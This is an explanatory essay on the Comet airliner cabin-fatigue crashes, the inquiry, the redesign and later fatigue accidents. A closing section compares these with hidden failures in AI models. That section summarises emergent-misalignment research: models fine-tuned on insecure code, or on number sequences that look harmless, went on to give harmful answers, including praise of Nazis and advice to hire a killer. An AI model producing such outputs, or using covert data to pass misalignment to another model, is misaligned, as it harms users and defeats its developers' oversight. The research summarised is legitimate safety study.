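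The RAE had also found three real defects, but the wreckage ruled them out as causes. The wing had a relatively low resistance to fatigue near the wheel wells, but the Elba aircraft's wings had broken elsewhere, after the cabin burst. Fuel from the tank vents could have entered a part of the wing near the jet pipes, but the fire had started only after the cabin broke up. The third defect was that refuelling could sometimes damage the outer tanks. Lord Cohen also asked de Havilland for more evidence about the cabin pressure valves, and was satisfied that dangerous over-pressure was too unlikely to be a probable cause.

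Bruno Jablonsky, an engineer who specialised in wooden propellers, proposed the only rival explanation at the inquiry. De Havilland had used an adhesive called Redux to fix the cabin's skin to its stringers, the long strips that stiffen the skin. Jablonsky argued that as a Comet climbed into cold air, the skin would become as much as 60 or 70°C colder than the stringers and shrink more. This would strain the glue, which might fail after repeated flights. He had examined the wreckage and believed he could see where the glue had failed.

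During test flights of another Comet, the RAE measured the temperature of the skin and stringers in steady flight and concluded that the difference between them would probably not exceed about 10°C. Jablonsky objected that steady flight was not a good guide to a climb. Lord Cohen thought this objection had some force and relied mainly on other evidence. The glue, Redux, had given no trouble in two earlier de Havilland aircraft. It had parted in the wreckage near the open end of the rear cabin, but the impact with the sea had broken every other kind of fastening there too. The glue in the tank aircraft is the most persuasive evidence, because it had been through the heating and cooling that Jablonsky described. That aircraft had flown 3,521 hours for BOAC, and its glue showed no sign of weakness before or after the test.

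Tye could not name a cause that the RAE had failed to consider. Lord Cohen decided "unhesitatingly" that fatigue had caused the Elba cabin to fail, and de Havilland and BOAC both accepted the RAE's conclusion. An argument by elimination fails if the list of possible causes omits the real one, and BOAC's earlier committee had listed six causes and missed the right one. The Elba case was stronger than Tye's formula required, because the RAE also had direct evidence of fatigue at the place where the cabin had probably begun to split.

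### The weaker case for Naples

Investigators had none of that physical evidence for the Naples aircraft. Searchers had recovered some seats, a few other floating items and six bodies, but the rest was too deep to salvage. Pathologists found nothing inconsistent with a burst cabin but, as at Elba, could not determine the cause of a burst from the injuries. The RAE said it could form no definite opinion, and added only that the explanation for Elba "appears to be applicable".

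The RAE had used the wreckage from the Elba crash to rule out the wing, the fuel vents and refuelling damage as causes. It could not rule them out in the same way for Naples, though it had some reasons to think wing fatigue unlikely. The tank test was also weaker evidence for Naples, because that aircraft had made fewer flights. According to The Press, Walker told the inquiry that the Elba aircraft would definitely have been in danger, but that the Naples aircraft was either in danger or getting near it. The case for the same cause at Naples depended mostly on the similarity between the two crashes. The FAA says investigators thought the cause was "most likely the same", which goes further than Lord Cohen did.

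### Sixteen cracks in another Comet

The RAE later tested the cabin of another Comet, G-ALYR, which had made 747 pressurised flights. Atkinson and colleagues, who reported the results, applied cabin pressure but no wing loads. They watched for cracks and repaired most of them before the cabin could tear open. By the end, the cabin had been through 11,319 pressure cycles, including its flights, and fatigue cracks had appeared at sixteen corners of nine windows and two escape hatches.

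All sixteen cracks began at countersunk rivet holes near the corners of the openings, rather than at the edges, where the stress in the skin was highest. The stress at the outer row of rivets was about 20,000 pounds per square inch, perhaps half the stress at the edge, but a sharp-edged hole might triple it. The rivets attached a frame meant to reinforce the opening, so the reinforcement itself created stress concentrations.

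The cracks would also have been hard to catch in service. The staff usually first saw a crack when it was about a quarter of an inch long, and by then about 90 per cent of the life at that corner had gone. The staff knew where to look and had removed the paint, so Atkinson and colleagues doubted that ordinary inspections would have found cracks so early.

The first crack appeared at 5,248 cycles, and the first failure, or near-failure, came at about twice the life of the tank aircraft. Atkinson and colleagues attributed the difference largely to the missing wing loads. They may be right, especially since cracks grew about four times as fast in the tank aircraft. But only one cabin was tested with wing loads and one without, so scatter could also explain a twofold difference in life.

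No crack appeared at G-ALYR's aerial windows, although its cabin went through almost nine times as many cycles as the Elba aircraft's. This result fits less well with the explanation of the Elba crash. The estimated stress was also lower at the edge of the rear aerial window than at the worst passenger window corner, at 33,000 to 34,400 pounds per square inch compared with 47,700. The comparison is imperfect because the gauges at the aerial window were on a reinforcing plate, not on the skin.

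The finding about Elba still stands despite this, because the wreckage showed signs of fatigue. But it suggests that the roof of that aircraft had some local weakness, or that loads in service did damage that pressure alone did not. The RAE had already raised the first possibility in 1954, when it found manufacturing cracks near one of the openings in the Elba aircraft. It suspected that other cracks, too small for anyone to notice at the time, might have brought on fatigue sooner.

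## Why had the maker's own tests passed the cabin?

De Havilland applied the 18,000 pressure cycles that had reassured the Abell Committee to a real section of Comet cabin with windows in it. That section lasted almost six times as long as the aircraft in the water tank, in large part because the company had done strength tests on it some years earlier.

### Strength as a guarantee against fatigue

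British rules for pressure cabins set two limits. At 1⅓ P the cabin had to show no permanent change of shape, and at 2 P the metal was allowed to reach its breaking strength. De Havilland designed the Comet for 2½ P. It built two test sections of the cabin and raised the pressure in both to 2 P. One section covered the first 26 feet, from the nose almost to the wing, and the other covered 24 feet over the wing.

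According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report, the company went beyond the rules for two reasons. Windows and doors had burst on other aircraft, and it wanted a larger margin against that. It also believed, as did the Air Registration Board and other experts, that a cabin which survived 2 P undamaged would never fail by fatigue at P.

De Havilland's later objection to the RAE's stress figures suggests how the company reasoned. If stress is proportional to pressure, then at P no point in a cabin that holds 2P can be stressed above half its breaking strength, which for the Comet's skin was 32,500 pounds per square inch (psi). If life falls with the fifth power of stress, and the tank aircraft's 3,060 cycles correspond to a stress of 43,000 psi, a cabin whose most stressed point carried 32,500 psi would last about 12,000 cycles, a little more than the 10,000 flights de Havilland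 wanted.

So the rule of thumb was not foolish, but it left little room for variation in how long cabins lasted. A cabin that lasted only a third as long as the typical one would fail after about 4,000 flights. The more serious weakness was the assumption that stress rises in proportion to pressure up to 2 P.

### The test of 1953

In October 1952 a Ministry of Supply committee on military aircraft drafted a requirement for cabins to withstand repeated pressure as well as a single high pressure. De Havilland first learned of the problem through its chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, who sat on the committee. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed a similar requirement for civil aircraft, of 15,000 cycles at 1¼ P. The number of cycles represented an aircraft's lifetime of flights, and the extra pressure allowed for scatter. The Board also suggested that riveted joints and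 the frames of doors and windows might have to be strong enough for 3 P.

De Havilland reconsidered the Comet's cabin the next month, when no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights. It took the nose section from the earlier strength tests and applied P about 16,000 times. By September the section had been through 18,000 cycles, apparently including some 2,000 at slightly above P from the earlier programme. The skin then failed by fatigue at a window corner, starting from a small defect. The company was aiming for 10,000 flights, so a failure at 18,000 seemed to show an ample margin.

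In the lecture *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, Withey (2019), a metallurgist at the University of Birmingham, says the nose section was tested for 18,000 cycles and the centre section for another 16,000. The inquiry report gives both figures for the nose section and mentions no fatigue test of the centre section.

De Havilland's testing exceeded the legal requirements, as Withey observes, but fell well short of the new rules, which were still drafts. Under the fifth-power relation, a cycle at 1¼ P does about three times as much damage as a cycle at P, so the Board's 15,000 cycles were equivalent to roughly 45,000 at P. De Havilland had matched the number of cycles but not the pressure. The exponent of five has some support in the Comet's case, because Withey derived the same value from crack growth rates in two Comet cabins under test.

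### Average stress and peak stress

De Havilland had made some calculations before relying on tests. The simplest estimate is the hoop stress, which is the stress around the circumference of a plain cylinder. Atkinson and colleagues give the cabin's diameter as 10 feet 3 inches, so its radius was 61.5 inches. The skin was generally 0.028 inches thick, and 0.036 inches in the panels that held the windows. The hoop stress in the window panels at P was therefore 8.25 × 61.5 / 0.036, or about 14,100 pounds per square inch.

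| Place | Stress at P (pounds per square inch) | Share of breaking strength |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cylinder, general skin | 18,100 | 28% |
| Plain cylinder, window panels | 14,100 | 22% |
| General level the RAE measured, as given by Withey | about 10,000 | 15% |
| Near a window corner, de Havilland's average | 28,000 | 43% |
| Edge of the opening at a corner, RAE's estimate | 43,000 | 66% |

Withey suggests that the measured stress was lower than the calculated hoop stress because the cabin's ribs and stringers carried part of the load.

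De Havilland had taken the corners into account. Its figure of 28,000 was twice the hoop stress in a plain window panel, but it was an average and did not show the further rise close to the edge. Suppose, for illustration, that the stress fell steadily from 43,000 at the edge to 13,000 three inches away. The average over those three inches would be 28,000, and an engineer could calculate it correctly without knowing the peak.

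The peak stress would have been difficult to calculate, as it could differ greatly even between two corners of the same window. At one window on G-ALYR, the Comet that the RAE tested later, Atkinson and colleagues estimated 47,700 at the upper rear corner and 35,500 at the lower one. Under the fifth-power relation, the lower corner would last more than four times as long. De Havilland thought that no available method would calculate the peak reliably, and preferred to build specimens and test them. Testing was sensible as long as the specimens wore out in the same way as the aircraft.

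### How an overload lengthened the life of the specimen

The maker's tests did not reveal the cabin's weakness, partly because the nose section had already been pressurised to 2 P, twice the working pressure. The assessors explained that the metal at the window corners had survived that pressure by stretching permanently, so the stress there never reached 86,000 lb per square inch, double the RAE's figure of 43,000.

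The overload at least doubled the stretch at the corner, but it did not double the stress. The specification for the Comet's skin alloy, which Atkinson and colleagues reproduce, guaranteed elastic behaviour only up to about 45,000 pounds per square inch. Above that, the metal keeps stretching while the stress rises much more slowly. If the metal had stayed elastic, it would have had to stretch by about 0.9 per cent to reach 86,000 pounds per square inch. The real metal at the corner had to stretch by that much or somewhat more. The specification required thicker sheets of the same alloy to stretch by at least 8 per cent before breaking, so the corner could give way slightly without tearing.

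When de Havilland released the pressure, most of the skin sprang back to its original size. The metal at the corner was now slightly too long for its place, so the surrounding skin compressed it. This metal began every later cycle in compression, and the cabin pressure had to undo that compression before it could put the metal in tension.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the stress at the corner levelled off at 45,000 during the overload. Releasing 2 P takes away 86,000, leaving the corner at 41,000 in compression. Applying P then adds 43,000, so the final pull is only 2,000. If the stress had climbed to the breaking strength of 65,000, the final pull would have been 22,000. A real corner would lie between these extremes, so the pull at P would be at most about half the 43,000 in a new cabin. The stress still changed by 43,000 in each cycle, so fatigue did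 not stop. But cracks grow mainly when they are pulled open, and the corner was in compression for much of each cycle.

Engineers call this pre-loading. The FAA describes it as cold-working and says it gave the corners "fundamentally different material characteristics". The inquiry's technical assessors explained it by how the distribution of stress changed. Their account is more useful because it explains why the benefit appeared exactly where the cabin was weakest. Withey adds that the overload probably deformed any existing cracks in a way that made them less harmful.

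Aircraft in service had no such protection. The inquiry report states that the tank aircraft had never been above 1⅓ P, and the FAA says no production Comet had been to 2 P. On the same rough calculation, a test to 1⅓ P would have reduced the later pull at the corner to about 31,000 at best, and might not have reduced it at all. Sean Brady, an engineer who investigates structural failures, writes that every Comet passed a test at 2 P before it entered service. That would have made the nose section representative of aircraft in service in this respect, but both the inquiry report and the FAA contradict it.

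### Other differences between the specimen and the aircraft

The nose section was open at the back, where it would have joined the rest of the cabin, so de Havilland closed it with a stiff bulkhead. A cabin swells slightly under pressure, but the bulkhead kept the skin attached to it from swelling with the rest. The windows were fairly close to the bulkhead, so the assessors thought the stress around them might have differed appreciably from that in a complete aircraft. They could not say whether the bulkhead made the section stronger or weaker. They had the same doubt about earlier tests, in which de Havilland mounted window panels about three feet square on a steel box and found that they withstood nearly 20 pounds per square inch.

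The nose section also ended before the wing. When the RAE tested G-ALYR, the windows over the wing cracked earliest and most often. Atkinson and colleagues point out that these windows had tighter corners than the escape hatches further forward, and that the skin there was under about 20 per cent more stress. The Elba cabin had split above the front of the wing, roughly where the nose section stopped. So de Havilland's only recorded fatigue test of the cabin left out the part that later proved most likely to crack.

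It is hard to say how much each difference mattered. The FAA attributes the nose section's long life "in large part" to pre-loading, whereas the assessors called pre-loading "at any rate a partial explanation". G-ALYR is a useful comparison because it had never been pressurised to 2 P and, like the nose section, was tested without wing loads. The hatch that failed on the tank aircraft after 3,060 cycles lasted 11,246 on G-ALYR, nearly four times as long. The nose section lasted 18,000 cycles, only 1.6 times as long as the hatch on G-ALYR.

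Each of these figures comes from a single specimen, so scatter alone could account for much of the difference. Still, the comparison supports the assessors' more cautious wording, since most of the gap between the tank aircraft and the nose section could have arisen without any pre-loading.

### What engineers knew about fatigue

Engineers knew about metal fatigue long before the Comet crashes, contrary to a popular story that they discovered it in the wreckage. Aerossurance notes that Wilhelm Albert published the first article on the subject in 1837 and that fatigue caused railway failures in Britain and France in the 1840s. Aircraft designers took it up late. According to Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2015), designers in the 1930s concentrated on resistance to single heavy loads and gave fatigue little or no thought. The industry began testing wings because those of certain transport aircraft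 had failed unexpectedly early in turbulent air.

The public had heard of the danger too. Nevil Shute, a novelist who had been an aircraft engineer, published *No Highway* in 1948. Its hero is a scientist at Farnborough who predicts that a new airliner's tailplane will break off through fatigue and struggles to make anyone believe him. A contributor to *Comet 1 fatigue problems* (2014), a discussion on a pilots' forum, calls the book "very prescient". It was prescient about fatigue in airliners and about the laboratory, but the tailplane fails from vibration, and nothing in the plot would have made a reader worry about cabin pressure.

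Engineers knew much less about failure at high stress after a few thousand cycles, now called low-cycle fatigue. In a letter printed in IMechE's *Learning from past mistakes*, a man who was a junior member of the RAE's structures department in 1954 writes that this kind of fatigue "was not understood at the time".

Engineers also had no way to calculate how quickly a crack would grow. Paul Paris and Fazil Erdogan did not propose the standard method until 1963. Their formula is da/dN = A(ΔK)^m, where da/dN is the crack's growth in one cycle and A and m are constants for the material. ΔK combines the change in stress with the crack's current length, so a crack grows faster as it gets longer.

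Withey applied this formula to the Elba aircraft. He examined a replica of the broken edge under an electron microscope and identified a probable starting crack about 1.5 millimetres long at the bolt hole. Using the calculated hoop stress for the general skin, he estimated a life of 1,272 cycles, compared with the 1,290 pressurised flights the aircraft had made.

The agreement is closer than the method can justify. With a starting crack of 1 millimetre, the same calculation gives about 2,300 cycles. With the lower general stress that the RAE measured instead of the calculated stress, it gives about 28,000. Even if designers in 1953 had had the formula, they would still have needed to know the size of a flaw that was probably hidden under a bolt head.

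Withey concludes that the way high stress and manufacturing flaws combined was beyond the science of the early 1950s. That seems right about how long a particular cabin would last, but it is less convincing about the stress itself, since strain gauges already existed and Hall calculated the approximate peak for the inquiry. Pre-loading was also already known. The assessors described it as a process "whose general nature is understood" and said that engineers had sometimes used it deliberately to make parts last longer. Harper told the inquiry that he had known it might have lengthened the life of the nose section. So in 1953 engineers understood that metal fatigues, and some of them knew that an overload can delay it, but nobody knew how severe the fatigue would be at the corners of the Comet's windows.

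### Whether anyone was to blame

Harper's defence was that the margin was large enough to absorb any error from pre-loading. The nose section had lasted 18,000 cycles and the most-used Comet had made about 800 flights, so the test would have had to exaggerate the cabin's life more than twentyfold before any aircraft was in immediate danger. Variation in fatigue life between cabins did not obviously undermine this argument. If the nose section had been the strongest of a group whose lives varied by nine to one, the weakest would still have lasted 2,000 flights. The test turned out to exaggerate the Elba aircraft's life about fourteenfold, which required several errors in the same direction.

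Lord Cohen accepted the argument as reasonable given what was known at the time. He also declined to blame de Havilland for calculating stresses approximately, using few strain gauges or trusting the test to 2 P, since the company had followed what was then good engineering practice. He formally concluded that no party's wrongful act, default or negligence had caused the Elba accident.

The FAA is more critical of the choice of specimen, which it calls a "significant misstep". It also cites a January 1948 version of a general British rule that required the probability of a disastrous fatigue failure in the main structure to be "extremely remote". The Comet did not meet that standard. But a company can break such a rule without knowing it, and the Air Registration Board, which wrote the rules, had relied on the same belief about 2 P.

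The finding is easier to defend for the decision to keep flying in 1953 than for the company's wider confidence. Harper's margin covered the fleet as it then stood and for some time ahead. But de Havilland also concluded that the cabin would safely outlast its target of ten years in service. A single test on a pre-loaded, incomplete section was poor evidence for that, even by the standards of the Board's own draft. A later documentary went much further, alleging that secret letters had warned de Havilland of fatigue in the fuselage and that the company refused to test for it. In a Times report copied to a forum as *A link to The Times did not work, so here it is*, a defender of the company said he believed the letters concerned the wing, though he had not been given them.

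## What did the redesign change, and did it end fatigue accidents?

Lord Cohen blamed nobody for the Elba crash, but he also had to recommend how to prevent another. Much of what he recommended came from de Havilland, whose lawyer submitted a statement of the company's planned changes on 23 November 1954, the day before the hearings ended. Lord Cohen agreed with the statement and attached it to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report.

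### What de Havilland promised

De Havilland said it would build the cabin from thicker sheet and strengthen and redesign the windows and other openings. It wanted to lower the general stress enough that a rivet hole, a bolt hole or an accidental crack would no longer be dangerous. It planned to test sections of the new cabin, and then a complete cabin, under repeated pressure cycles. The company would approve the repair of a crack, whether it appeared in the factory or in service, only if the repaired part would be as strong and last as long as an uncracked one.

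The statement also covered the three other faults that the RAE had ruled out as causes at Elba but not at Naples. De Havilland would strengthen the wing around the wheel wells, alter the fuel vents and find a way to prevent damage to the tanks during refuelling. The company had also turned the engines' jets slightly, because the exhaust had been shaking the sides of the cabin and cracking the skin. De Havilland made so many changes at once that nobody can tell from the later Comets' record how much each one helped.

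### Drilling holes or lowering the stress

De Havilland already had a way of treating cracks. While building the Elba aircraft, its workers found three cracks in the reinforcing plates around the aerial windows and reported them as major defects. With the approval of the chief inspector and the design department, they drilled a hole one sixteenth of an inch across to stop the cracks spreading.

Drilling works because it blunts the extremely sharp tips of a crack, which lowers the stress there. For a narrow opening of length 2a in a stretched sheet, with ends of radius r, the stress at the ends is roughly S(1 + 2√(a/r)), where S is the stress in the surrounding sheet. If a crack is a fifth of an inch long, as one of these was, and its tips have a radius of one ten-thousandth of an inch, the formula gives a stress of 64 times S, although real metal would stretch before reaching that. Drilling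 a sixteenth-inch hole at each end reduces the multiple to about 4.6.

The stress at the edge of a drilled hole is still high. If the surrounding stress is 8,000 pounds per square inch, the peak is about 37,000. If it is 20,000, the formula gives 92,000, far more than the alloy can withstand, so the metal at the hole would stretch permanently and might soon crack again. All the witnesses who discussed drilling thought it reasonable for small cracks where the stress was low. Lord Cohen found that it would have been appropriate here too if the stress had been as low as de Havilland believed.

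The wreckage contained evidence that drilling a hole at the end of a crack did not always stop it from growing. Investigators found a further crack in the skin at another corner of the rear aerial window, with a hole at each end and no paperwork to show who had approved the drilling. The crack had grown past one of the holes in service, although the cabin did not split there.

Professor Murphy, the metallurgist who thought the exact starting point of the fracture unimportant, told the inquiry that the first priority was to lower the general stress. This would let a designer tolerate the small variations that occur in any factory, rather than having to keep "guarding against most minute variations from the ideal".

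A calculation illustrates his argument. Suppose a sound window corner lasts 3,060 cycles, as the tank aircraft did, and a hidden flaw raises the stress at another corner by 30 per cent. Under the power law for fatigue life, again with m = 5 only as an illustration, the flawed corner lasts a little over a quarter as long, since 1.3^5 is about 3.7.

| Stress compared with the original cabin | Life of a sound corner (cycles) | Life of a flawed corner (cycles) |
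|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,060 | 820 |
| 80% | 9,300 | 2,500 |
| 60% | 39,000 | 10,600 |
| 50% | 98,000 | 26,000 |

The flaw shortens the corner's life by the same proportion in every row. But at 60 per cent of the original stress, even the flawed corner lasts longer than the 10,000 flights de Havilland wanted. In the original cabin, a perfect repair could only restore the flawed corner's life to 3,060 flights. Repairs also help only where someone has found the crack, and a cabin has so many corners and rivet holes that one could be missed. One missed flaw is enough to burst the cabin. Lower stress protects every corner, including those nobody has inspected.

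Thicker skin adds weight. According to Atkinson and colleagues, the Comet 1's pressure cabin was 70 feet long. A plain aluminium tube of that length, with the cabin's diameter and skin thickness, would weigh about 900 pounds. Doubling its thickness would therefore add about 900 pounds, less than 1 per cent of the aircraft's maximum weight of 107,000 pounds. But that is also the weight of four or five passengers with their luggage, and the Comet 1 had only 36 seats. The first Comet was short of engine power, so its designers had good reason to save that weight while they believed the cabin was strong enough.

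Riveting extra metal around the openings would have added less weight than thickening the whole skin, but it would have been less reliable because rivet holes also concentrate stress, as the cracks in G-ALYR showed.

### The Comet 4 in service

De Havilland first strengthened some of the existing aircraft. In IMechE's *Readers letters*, someone who saw window and hatch samples crack in pressure tests recalls that some Comet 1s received a second outer skin, riveted over the first along the windows and hatches. This is one person's memory, and the FAA found no directive ordering changes to Comets in service. A few Comet 1s are known to have flown again with thicker skins, some of them with oval windows, and with a limit on how many more times their crews could pressurise them.

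The Comet 4 first flew in April 1958, and BOAC began flying it between London and New York on 4 October that year. It had oval windows and a much thicker skin than the Comet 1. Its engines produced about twice the thrust, which made a heavier cabin easier to carry.

The oval windows are the best-known part of the redesign. In his lecture on the crashes, Withey argued that de Havilland chose the shape because an oval frame was easier to glue to the skin, which let the company leave out the rivets. That would have removed the kind of hole where cracks had started. An oval opening also has no tight corners, so it would probably have lowered the stress, even if that was not the company's main reason for choosing it.

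De Havilland delivered 76 Comet 4s, and airlines flew them until 1981. Nine had fatal accidents. Six flew into terrain, and the other three crashes involved a failed instrument, bad weather and a bomb. None of the nine accidents has been attributed to cabin fatigue. An aircraft that makes two flights a day passes 3,060 flights in a little over four years, and some Comet 4s flew for more than fifteen, so a cabin as weak as the old one would almost certainly have failed. Maintenance may also have helped, because operators checked their Comets for cracks, including with X-rays.

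The Comet lost its market lead despite the redesign. Pan American began flying the larger and faster Boeing 707 across the Atlantic in the same month that BOAC started its new Comet service.

### The new rules for tests

The Air Registration Board had meanwhile decided to change how it approved new airliners. On 12 November 1954 Sir Lionel Heald, who represented the Attorney-General, told the inquiry that the Board would want makers to test complete pressure cabins in water tanks, at least until engineers understood fatigue much better. Makers would have to set aside at least two airframes of each new type, one to test strength under a steady load and the other to test fatigue. Lord Cohen also thought two complete cabins would probably be necessary.

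According to the FAA, a July 1956 revision of the British rules required a fatigue test on a complete pressure cabin that the maker had not already used for strength tests. This corrected two faults in de Havilland's 1953 test, which used an incomplete cabin that lasted misleadingly long because it had been pre-loaded. Lord Cohen also wanted designers to calculate the stress throughout the cabin and check the results with many more strain gauges. That advice may have been just as valuable, since a designer who measures a high stress at a corner can act on it before fatigue testing begins.

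De Havilland's tests of its next jet airliner, the Trident, show how much practice had changed. *Research and Testing* (1963), a notice in an engineering journal, reports that the Trident's main fuselage and wing had completed 40,000 simulated flights in a water tank at the company's Hatfield works with no evidence of fatigue. The nose and tail sections had completed the same number in separate tests. This was thirteen times the number of flights that the Comet in the RAE's tank had survived.

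A test on one airframe still cannot measure how much fatigue life varies between airframes. Lord Cohen accepted that testing many cabins was virtually impracticable, so the maker has to run the single test for much longer than any aircraft will fly. If the Trident specimen had been the strongest of a group whose lives varied by nine to one, its 40,000 simulated flights would mean that the weakest could be relied on for only about 4,400. That assumption is pessimistic, and the specimen had not failed at 40,000. Because a tank test also simplifies the loads of real flight, Atkinson and colleagues recommend reproducing them as closely as practical and then making an allowance for what the test omits.

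### Safe-life, fail-safe and damage-tolerant design

Better tests show how long a structure will last, but designers also have to decide what should happen if it cracks sooner than expected.

The Comet was a safe-life design, which means the maker estimates how many flights a part can safely make and the operator repairs or replaces it by then. The method depends on that estimate, because nothing else protects the aircraft if a crack grows early. The cabin of the Comet that crashed off Elba lasted only about an eighth of the flights de Havilland had planned for.

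In a fail-safe structure, other parts can carry the load if one breaks, and strong members in the skin stop or divert a spreading crack. The FAA notes that Boeing designed the 707 this way, and that the method often makes an aircraft heavier or more complicated.

The tests on G-ALYR showed that cracks can be delayed, but that the first Comet's structure did little to delay them. Where rivets fastened the skin to the cabin's ribs, a crack that ran into a rivet hole stopped there for a time, much as it would at a drilled hole. One crack stopped for more than 1,800 cycles. Ribs attached only by bolts had no effect. Once a crack had grown about two inches past a rib, it could spread suddenly, and one such crack tore open about 12 feet of the cabin in a single cycle.

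Damage-tolerant design has since absorbed both methods. It starts by assuming that cracks exist. Engineers work out how large a crack must be before an inspector can find it, how large it can become before the structure fails, and how many flights it takes to grow from one size to the other. Inspections must be frequent enough to find the crack within that number of flights.

On this approach the Comet 1 would have been very hard to keep safe. One crack in G-ALYR was 0.2 inches long when staff first saw it, and 794 cycles later it was about to burst the cabin. Fitting two inspections into that period would mean inspecting at least every 400 flights or so. But an ordinary inspector might have missed the crack until it was an inch long, and at the growth rate that Atkinson and colleagues report, about half of the 794 cycles would have passed by then. The interval then falls to about 200 flights,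 or about 50 at the faster growth seen in the tank aircraft. At 50 flights, an aircraft flying twice a day would need a careful search of every window corner about once a month.

### Lusaka and Aloha

The redesign of the Comet was decisive in the sense that it stopped the same defect from destroying another Comet. It did not end fatigue accidents, and the FAA lists three later ones alongside the Comet's.

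On 14 May 1977 a Boeing 707 belonging to the British airline Dan-Air lost its right tailplane while landing at Lusaka in Zambia, killing all six people aboard. Fatigue had broken the rear spar, one of the tailplane's main beams, and the cabin played no part. British investigators concluded that the fail-safe structure around the spar was inadequate. They also criticised the inspections, which had not found the crack. In a fail-safe design, a second part can carry the load for a time after the first breaks, but inspectors still need to find the break before the second part fails too.

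In 1978 the United States made damage tolerance the normal standard for new large airliners. The Lusaka crash strengthened the case for this, but the US Air Force had already adopted the approach in 1974, after a manufacturing flaw caused an F-111 to lose a wing in 1969. British and American regulators also had the makers of older airliners draw up extra inspection programmes, because many of those aircraft were still flying under the earlier rules.

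Fatigue opened a pressure cabin again on 28 April 1988, eleven years after Lusaka, when about 18 feet of the forward cabin tore away from an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 over Hawaii. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. It had made almost 90,000 flights, about seventy times as many as the Elba Comet. According to the FAA's summary, the causes were fatigue and failed bonding that nobody had detected. The glue between overlapping sheets of skin had failed, so the rivets had to carry the load, and cracks started at many countersunk holes along the same row.

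The Aloha 737's cracks also began at countersunk holes, but the problem was different from the Comet's. The Comet's cabin was too highly stressed when it was new, whereas the 737's had deteriorated over nineteen years. Boeing had intended the 737's structure to turn a long crack aside, so that the skin would open in a small flap and let the pressure out. That works when the metal ahead of the crack is sound. On the Aloha aircraft that metal was also cracked, and the small cracks joined up. An inspection schedule based on the growth of one crack can miss this danger, because the skin can fail along a row of cracks while each of them is still short.

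The third accident on the FAA's list, in 1992, was again caused by fatigue outside the cabin. The pins that held an engine to the wing of an El Al Boeing 747 broke, and the engine knocked off the one beside it.

The response to Aloha took more than twenty years. In 1991 Congress passed a law that called for inspections of ageing airliners and reviews of their maintenance records. From 1998 American rules required makers of new aircraft types to show, with evidence from full-scale fatigue tests, that widespread cracking would not occur within the aircraft's design life. In 2010 regulators also required makers to set a limit, in flights or flying hours, beyond which the engineering evidence no longer supports keeping an airliner in service. This limit brought back part of the safe-life idea, because regulators cannot rely on inspectors to find every small crack in an old fleet.

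De Havilland fixed the defect in the Comet's cabin within about four years of the Naples crash. Controlling fatigue in ageing fleets took another half-century of rule-making, and it still depends on airlines carrying out required inspections and retiring aircraft on time.

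## Is the inside of an AI model hidden in the way fatigue was?

De Havilland could redesign the Comet's cabin within a few years because engineers already understood the ideas that explained the Elba crash. The weakness had stayed hidden because nobody had measured how severe fatigue, a known process, was at one spot in the cabin.

A failure can also be hidden because no adequate theory of it exists. Suppose an engineer in 1820, before anyone had written about metal fatigue, had a perfect strain gauge. He would have measured the stress at a window corner correctly, seen that it was below the metal's breaking strength, and concluded that the part would always be safe. More measurements would not have helped until someone had worked out how the number of loads a metal survives depends on stress.

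The Comet was almost entirely a case of missing measurement, although engineers in 1952 also had a poor understanding of failure after a few thousand cycles. AI developers likewise need better measurements if they know the processes behind AI failures, but otherwise they first have to find out what is worth measuring.

The Comet's cracks started under paint and bolt heads, but anyone who has a model's weights can read each one exactly. They can also record its activations, the intermediate numbers the computer calculates in getting from a question to an answer. It is harder to work out what these billions of numbers imply about the model's behaviour.

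### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Researchers call a model misaligned when it behaves harmfully in ways its developers did not intend. The best-studied case of unexpected misalignment began with a narrow programming exercise. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported it in February 2025 and describe it, along with later experiments, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

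Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards, as expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

The researchers then asked the model eight questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They sampled many answers to each and had another model score them for harm. About 20 per cent were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some praised Nazi ideology, and one suggested that a user who was tired of her husband should hire a killer. The rate was about 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1. These figures depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing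 Persona Subspace*, notes that the original experiments gave only 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 questions.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, and they ran three controls to narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it, so further training on code was not enough. A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but it did not give harmful answers to innocent questions. In the third control, the insecure code stayed the same but the user openly asked for flawed code, for example for teaching, and similar misbehaviour did not appear. The researchers inferred that the misalignment depended on the intent the examples implied.

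The third control may not hold for every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller model, which gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time after training on the educational version. Either implied intent matters only in more capable models, or it is not the whole explanation.

In other experiments, the cause was harder to see in the training data. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it produce number sequences. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned a model on the numbers alone. That model also became misaligned, most strongly when questions had the same format as the training data. Some sequences contained numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A similar experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals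 in data* filtered out 34 such numbers. Training on the remaining sequences, which would look harmless to a person checking them, could still pass misalignment from one model to another.

Betley and colleagues wrote that the first results surprised even researchers in the field, and they still list the cause as an open question. This is the biggest difference from the Comet. An engineer who measured 43,000 pounds per square inch at a window corner in 1953 would have had good reason to worry, but someone who had read every example in the insecure code data in early 2025 would have had no established reason to expect a model trained on it to give advice about hired killers.

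### Tracing the misbehaviour to features

Four months after the first report, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they used a sparse autoencoder, a second program trained to rewrite each long list of activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers can often guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most.

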